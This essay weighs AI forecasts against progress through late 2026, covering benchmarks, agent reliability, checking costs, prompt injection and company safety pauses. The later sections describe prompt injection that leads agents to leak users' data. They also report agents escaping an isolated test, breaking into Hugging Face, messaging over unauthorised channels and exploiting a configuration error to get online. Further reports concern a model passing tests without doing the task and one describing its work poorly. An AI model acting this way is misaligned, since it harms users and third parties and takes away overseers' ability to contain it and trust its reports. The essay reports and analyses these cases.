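All three forecasts look too low, though the evidence differs a lot in strength.

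In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score that the median expert expected at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute asked, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but by only a few problems.

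The time horizon is a better measure of what agents can do, and the panel expected it to grow surprisingly slowly. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the institute asked in April 2026, and the panel forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend but is slower than recent estimates of about one every four months. At the faster pace, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours, close to the six that Todd forecast.

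The panel's longer forecasts are even harder to reconcile with the trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow, or thought little about how their two answers fit together. METR's new test suite could make the forecasts harder to grade, since its results may not be comparable with those from the old tasks.

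Only the question about work hours, of the three, measures use. It covers any generative AI, so it includes both an accountant who asks a chatbot to explain a formula and one who delegates the month's accounts to an agent. The experts expected the share of work hours to reach 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to the prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* If the 5.7% figure for 2025 is right, the share needs to grow by only about 40% in two years to match the 2027 forecast.

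Superforecasters weren't consistently better or worse than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers an earlier tournament, which the institute ran in 2022 with 169 people. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions also covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, so the result is weak evidence about skill at forecasting AI.

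### What AI researchers expected

The group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, when it began the work behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). That paper was cautious about relying on experts, citing a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also gave two reasons to hope that the survey would be more reliable: technical progress is often regular over long periods, and the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess.

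AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before any of the products in the 2025 agent forecasts came out. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. If OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds, that date was about 28 years too late.

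LEAP asked its experts an easier question, and their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If a mathematician proved a theorem with a lot of help from Claude, that could count under LEAP's question but probably not under the one from AI Impacts.

The mathematics answer suggests that people who know how to train a model don't necessarily know when it will do something new, though this is only one answer from the survey, and mathematics is probably the subject the researchers forecast worst. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper looked back on 2022 and 2023 and concluded that progress in language models had surprised both researchers and superforecasters.

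### How one forecaster went wrong

Cotra, a METR researcher, forecast a 24-hour time horizon, which began to look too low within weeks. She came third in AI Digest's survey and published her mistakes, so they show the kinds of errors a good forecaster makes.

For 2025, she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. On Planned Obsolescence, she explained that she had at first blamed her misunderstanding of the question, which she thought was about revenue over the whole year. That figure did turn out close to $17 billion. She then realised that the misunderstanding hadn't affected her answer, because she had multiplied AI Digest's starting figure by the growth she expected. She suspected the starting figure instead.

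Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated economic measures, the reverse of the usual pattern. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, published an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament in which people had underestimated benchmark progress and slightly overestimated economic measures.

She adjusted her forecasts for 2026. She forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached that in August. She also predicted a score of 169 on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, in line with another year of the recent trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September.

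More unusually, she listed ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the easier five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder five. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her verdicts from 13 August.

| Area | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player | Not yet |
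| Planning events | A child's party for 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Four minutes with a plot | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Making games | A simple two-hour story game | Probably | An excellent ten-hour adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

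Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, but that depends heavily on two doubtful cases, the story game and the mathematics paper. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, and about 61% of the time had passed by mid-August. Counting the doubtful cases, there were four successes by then, or 80% of the expected total, which is about 1.3 times the expected pace. Without them there were two, which is about 0.7 times the expected pace.

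Event planning is the area most like the work that companies promised agents would do, and it had progressed least. Planning a party involves the same kind of searching, messaging and paying as the trip to Lisbon. Cotra thought every component existed, but she couldn't find an example of an agent doing the whole job. She used Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol to help with the grading. Fable's answer was that an agent had probably planned a party without anyone writing about it, but Cotra agreed with Sol's more doubtful answer.

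She also warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI than an employer's vague request to "sort out the Christmas party".

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026, Todd argued that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and only by a little. His rule of thumb was that whatever company leaders expected within six months would happen in six to 18 months.

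He said he had also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, as a member of LEAP, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. AI had already passed 40% by the end of 2025. He blamed his error on setting his estimates halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when it was a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

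Todd's case about test scores is fairly strong, but "almost everyone" goes too far. AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while Todd's 32% was for a year later, and they were almost exactly right. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, as were those from Pimpale's trend line and *AI 2027*. Todd says superforecasters did worst, but they expected slightly faster progress than the experts on the 80% time horizon.

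The timing of his comparison also favours his conclusion. In October, a forecast for December 2026 can already be proved too low if AI has passed it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. The superforecasters' $90 billion already counts as a miss, while Todd's $225 billion is still open. Anyone who grades forecasts before they are due will find more underestimates than overestimates, even if the forecasters were right on average. Cotra's August grading has the same problem, though she left several tasks open.

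Todd's main examples are mathematics, programming puzzles, METR's tasks and revenue. Only the share of work hours measures how people use AI, and it includes chatbot use. None of these examples measures how often agents finish a job without help.

Revenue measures something between capability and deployment. Companies wouldn't pay almost $10 billion a month for something useless, so revenue is good evidence that agents weren't only hype. But customers pay for the text a model processes whether or not the job succeeds, and they pay more when the agent has to try again. Revenue also doesn't show how closely people supervise agents, because a programmer who checks every change brings in as much as one who trusts the agent completely.

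Todd's rule about company leaders works fairly well for coding at the most advanced companies. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and it took about fourteen for Anthropic's merged code. The AI mid-level engineer that Zuckerberg forecast seems to have arrived about half a year late. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because it fits any forecast that comes true on schedule or takes up to three times as long. Clinton forecast AI employees within a year, and under the rule they could arrive as late as April 2028.

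Multiplying the leaders' dates by three works much less well for the spread of agents to other jobs. It wouldn't have predicted how far Salesforce fell short of Benioff's billion agents, or how quickly most people gave up on ChatGPT agent.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world, which people often conflate. He thinks the first was clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that the expected growth and job losses haven't appeared. Todd doesn't really disagree with him about the second, since Todd had expected most of the economy to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". Someone can accept all of Todd's evidence about tests and still think, as Newport does, that companies oversold agents in 2025.

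### Different questions, different answers

The groups look easy to compare until one lines up what they forecast.

| Subject | AI Digest respondents | LEAP experts | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) |
| Use of AI | Not asked | 4% of work hours in 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 (Altman) |
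| Human-level AI | 2030 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 2026 to 2029 |

The two coding benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that the same model could score 88% on one and 14% on the other. Neither score shows what share of code AI will write, because that also depends on how many programmers use it.

The dates for human-level AI are also hard to compare, because its definition varies. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) compares LEAP's forecasts with the company leaders' dates in the last row, which refer to several different ideas of human-level AI. AI Digest asked its respondents about AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

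LEAP's forecasters also have to predict one another's judgments, because they are asked when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The 2050 date assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the experts gave AGI by 2050 roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%), not 50%. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

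Altman has said that there will be ten-person companies worth $1 billion "pretty soon". The institute asked the panel when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032. That threshold is much higher than Altman's, so a ten-person company worth $1 billion could appear next year and prove him right without resolving the panel's question.

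## Did the stages come in the predicted order, and what delayed them?

LEAP's experts and the company leaders disagree by about 20 years on when human-level AI will arrive, but forecasters disagree much less about the order of the stages before it. OpenAI's five levels, Anthropic's three stages and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay all start with AI that answers questions or helps with tasks, and put long, independent work later.

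### One time line

The table lists the stages by release date and gives the earliest clear example for each arrival test.

| Stage | Demonstrated | Released | Widely used | Reliable without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants for programmers | June 2021 | June 2022 | By 2023 | Not applicable |
| Chatbots | Before 2022 | November 2022 | Early 2023 | Not applicable |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | September 2024 | During 2025 | Not applicable |
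| Agents that use websites | October 2024 | January 2025 | Not in 2025 | Not yet |
| Coding agents | 2024 | February 2025 | Among programmers, mid-2025 | Not yet |
| Groups of agents | March 2023 | 2025 | No good measurement | Not yet |
| AI that makes mathematical discoveries | January 2026 | Only in part | Not yet | Only where a computer checks the proof |
| AI that runs an organisation | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

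The first row refers to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It went on general sale five months before ChatGPT came out, so even the earliest stages didn't follow the predicted order. Groups of agents were furthest from their predicted place in that order. AutoGPT demonstrated them 18 months before the first reasoning model, but useful products took another two years.

Progress was still very uneven in November 2026. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its library said they had formally verified Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, and early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI thought some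 testers had missed last-minute improvements.

### One sequence or several?

The first releases came in the order OpenAI predicted. It released a chatbot, then a reasoner, then an agent, and AI produced new mathematics afterwards. But this is only modest evidence that OpenAI could foresee the order. Chatbots were already on sale when staff saw its list of levels, and nothing has reached the fifth level, so only the three levels in between test the prediction. Those three can come in only six orders, and OpenAI itself chose to release a reasoner before an agent.

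The order also depends on the definition of OpenAI's third level. If an agent is any system that can take actions, AutoGPT qualifies, so level 3 came before level 2. If an agent has to work on a user's behalf for several days, level 4 came before level 3, because AI was making mathematical discoveries before it could work that long in most jobs.

The order of the stages varied by field. Programmers got assistants, then agents, then groups of agents, much as the timetables predicted. In mathematics, AI went from answering questions to proving new results without first becoming good at everyday errands. Waymo also skipped a level of driving automation. AI travel agents came out in January 2025 and have made much less progress since.

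The single sequence is partly right, because the same models power products in every field and some skills depend on others. A model that can't write code, for example, won't make a good coding agent. Kokotajlo used such dependencies to work out his order in 2021. But a forecaster can't use them to predict how long the gap between two skills will be, or the order of unrelated skills, such as booking travel and proving theorems.

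### Small errors add up

Booking a trip takes many steps, and an agent can make a mistake at any of them. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. An agent needs about 99.9% reliability per step to complete a 200-step task 80% of the time.

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task and that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real tasks often break both assumptions. For example, an agent that misreads the travel date at step 2 may make no new mistakes in the other 18 steps but still do them for the wrong week.

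An agent that corrects its own mistakes can do much better. Suppose its chance of getting a step right is p, it notices a share c of its mistakes, and it then tries the step once more with the same chance of success. The chance that the step ends well is:

p + (1 − p)cp

With p at 95%, the agent's chance of completing all 20 steps rises quickly as it notices more of its mistakes:

| Mistakes it notices | Chance of completing 20 steps |
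|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
| All | 95% |

An agent that notices four out of five mistakes does almost as well as one that makes only a fifth as many.

METR's results suggest that, at least in software, errors add up more slowly than they would if agents had a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human. At a constant risk, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have about a 6% chance on a four-hour task. On a typical METR curve, the chance is 23%. Agents may be correcting some of their mistakes, or some of the long tasks may happen to suit them.

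Trying again works only if the agent can undo the step, which it can't do after paying for a non-refundable flight.

### The cost of checking

A person can catch mistakes that an agent misses, but checking takes time. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews studies that compared the expected gains from AI tools with measured ones. In the clearest example, a METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to time spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code.

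In another trial, programmers wrote a small web server from scratch, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. They estimated the gain at only about 35%. A self-contained task like this is much easier to hand over to an AI than a change to a large program that has been developed over years.

Tools that draft doctors' notes have also fallen short of expectations. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which listens to an appointment and drafts the notes, saved five minutes per patient. A trial with 238 doctors found that DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time they spent on notes, while a rival product cut it by 9.5%. The doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. In another study, DAX saved about 46 seconds per patient, but doctors spent more time on records after hours.

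Lobentanzer blames three things: people don't fit the tools into their routine, checking uses up much of the time saved, and sellers often measure something different from what customers need. These are plausible reasons for agents to fall short too. But most of the tools in the review are assistants, and the 19% slowdown METR found was among programmers using models from early 2025, so it isn't a sound estimate for today's coding agents.

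An example shows why checking matters so much. Suppose an accountant takes 60 minutes to write a report and five to explain the task to an agent. If the agent fails, which happens a quarter of the time, the accountant has to write the report from scratch.

- If checking takes 20 minutes, the accountant spends 5 + 20 + (0.25 × 60) = 40 minutes on average and saves 20.
- If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 65 minutes and the agent wastes five.

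In the second case, halving the agent's failure rate would reduce the average time to 57.5 minutes, which would still make the agent barely worth using. Companies may therefore gain little from a more reliable agent until they trust it enough to check its work less.

### Why coding came first

Software is unusually easy to check. A programmer can run hundreds of automated tests in seconds and discard a change that fails. AI companies can use the same tests in training to score thousands of a model's attempts at a problem without a person reading them.

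Programming work is also already digital. An agent can read the code, the error messages and the history of past changes as text. It rarely needs to make a phone call, whereas an agent planning a wedding may have to deal with a florist who can only be reached by phone.

Finally, the people who build coding agents also use them. An Anthropic engineer may notice a problem with Claude Code in the morning and fix it the same day. Few AI engineers book corporate travel for a living, so they learn about problems with agents for that work much more slowly. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

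The same conditions help to explain the order of other fields.

| Field | Furthest stage by late 2026 | How someone checks the result | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Agents in daily use | Runs tests, then reviews the code | Usually little, before release |
| Mathematics | New results on questions people choose | Has a computer check a formal proof | Time |
| Business documents | Agents under supervision | Reads them | Sometimes a client |
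| Travel | Agents on sale, but not widely used | Asks whether the trip suits the traveller | Sometimes the fare |

Tests that are easy to run catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. One security analysis in Lobentanzer's review flagged problems in about a third of the Python code samples that Copilot generated. Models can also learn to pass the tests without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it.

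### Inventions, products and habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that researchers may invent a method in months, but turning it into a dependable product takes longer. Organisations then have to change how they work to adopt it, which can take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

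The argument fits most of what happened in 2025 and 2026. Agents appeared when companies said they would, but many firms were still only piloting them. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against measuring change by the number of users. They cited a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was involved in at most 3.5% of work hours.

Members of the AI Futures Project replied that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies such as the electric motor, because workers can start using tools like chatbots without waiting for their employers. Coding agents changed the way many programmers worked within about a year, which supports this reply.

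A more important reply is that AI could speed up AI research before it spreads through the economy, because the researchers who build it are also the first to use it. Better AI might then do much of the slow work of connecting systems and redesigning jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect new agents to take time to affect ordinary companies, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside Anthropic or OpenAI. It also can't be used to predict how long the delay will be for a particular job, and companies may adapt faster to software than they did to electricity.

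### Instructions hidden in web pages

Agents that read web pages are vulnerable to an attack called prompt injection, which chatbots mostly avoid. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a page as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions on the page. For example, somebody could hide a sentence on a hotel's page telling visiting agents to send their users' personal details to another address.

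The risk grows with what an agent is allowed to do. A chatbot that falls for the trick may give a silly answer, but an agent with access to email and a bank card could send private messages to a stranger or buy the wrong thing. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that books travel usually needs all three.

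Companies have reduced the problem but not solved it. In Anthropic's August 2025 tests of a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. Even a much lower rate could matter for an agent that visits millions of pages, because attackers can keep trying and will copy whatever works. Ordinary reliability tests don't measure this risk, since nobody is trying to make the agent fail.

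Companies therefore limit what their agents can do. They block some kinds of website, keep agents out of certain accounts, or make a person confirm each payment. These limits make agents safer but also less useful, because a traveller who has to watch for approval requests might as well book the flight themselves. They also mean a more capable model won't automatically get more freedom.

### Delays for safety in 2026

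In 2026, AI companies also began to worry about what their own agents might do to others. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites METR's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in.

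| When in 2026 | What the company held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI: some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks, but longer for larger runs |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead, on 17 November |
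| November | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI used the first pause to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

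OpenAI paused training again that month after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of its new defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training without internet access. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

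Explaining why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). This matters for forecasts of autonomy because an agent needs persistence to finish a long job alone, but the same persistence can make it look for a way around a restriction it should respect.

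Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explained that OpenAI had also found GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at describing to users the work it had done. That makes the work harder to check, so the safety problem was also partly a reliability problem.

Anthropic announced its latest delay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, is moving technical staff to safety and security work, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely.

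Critics doubt how much Anthropic has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But the blog notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, even if Anthropic has lost few sales because of it so far.

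None of these pauses explains why agents disappointed people in 2025, because they all came later. They were also fairly short. If the time horizon of a company's models normally doubled every four months, a complete six-week stop in progress would leave the horizon about a fifth shorter than expected on any later date. Anthropic's progress didn't stop completely, so the effect should be smaller.

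### Models that the public can't use

Longer delays may follow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Staff are debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some want training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic, which announced its pause in general releases six days later, said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

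Forecasters therefore need to separate what AI will be able to do from what companies will release. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that somebody will build a dependable office agent by the end of 2027 and, if one is built, a 50% chance that a company will release it by then. Another gives a 50% chance that it will be built and, if so, an 80% chance of release. Both forecast a 40% chance that customers will be able to buy one, though they disagree about the technology. If no such product appears, that alone won't show who was right.

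Forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of what companies release can differ in accuracy. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of proofs came from unreleased models, so a forecast about mathematical discovery could be right while one about products was wrong. OpenAI released Operator before it could reliably handle ordinary errands, so in that case a forecast about release looked better than one about ability.

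Politics could widen the gap. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree not to exceed a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame notes that no such agreement exists and that companies would struggle to compare their models, partly because they measure progress on different data. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If that becomes law, forecasts of how quickly AI will improve itself will have to include the wait.
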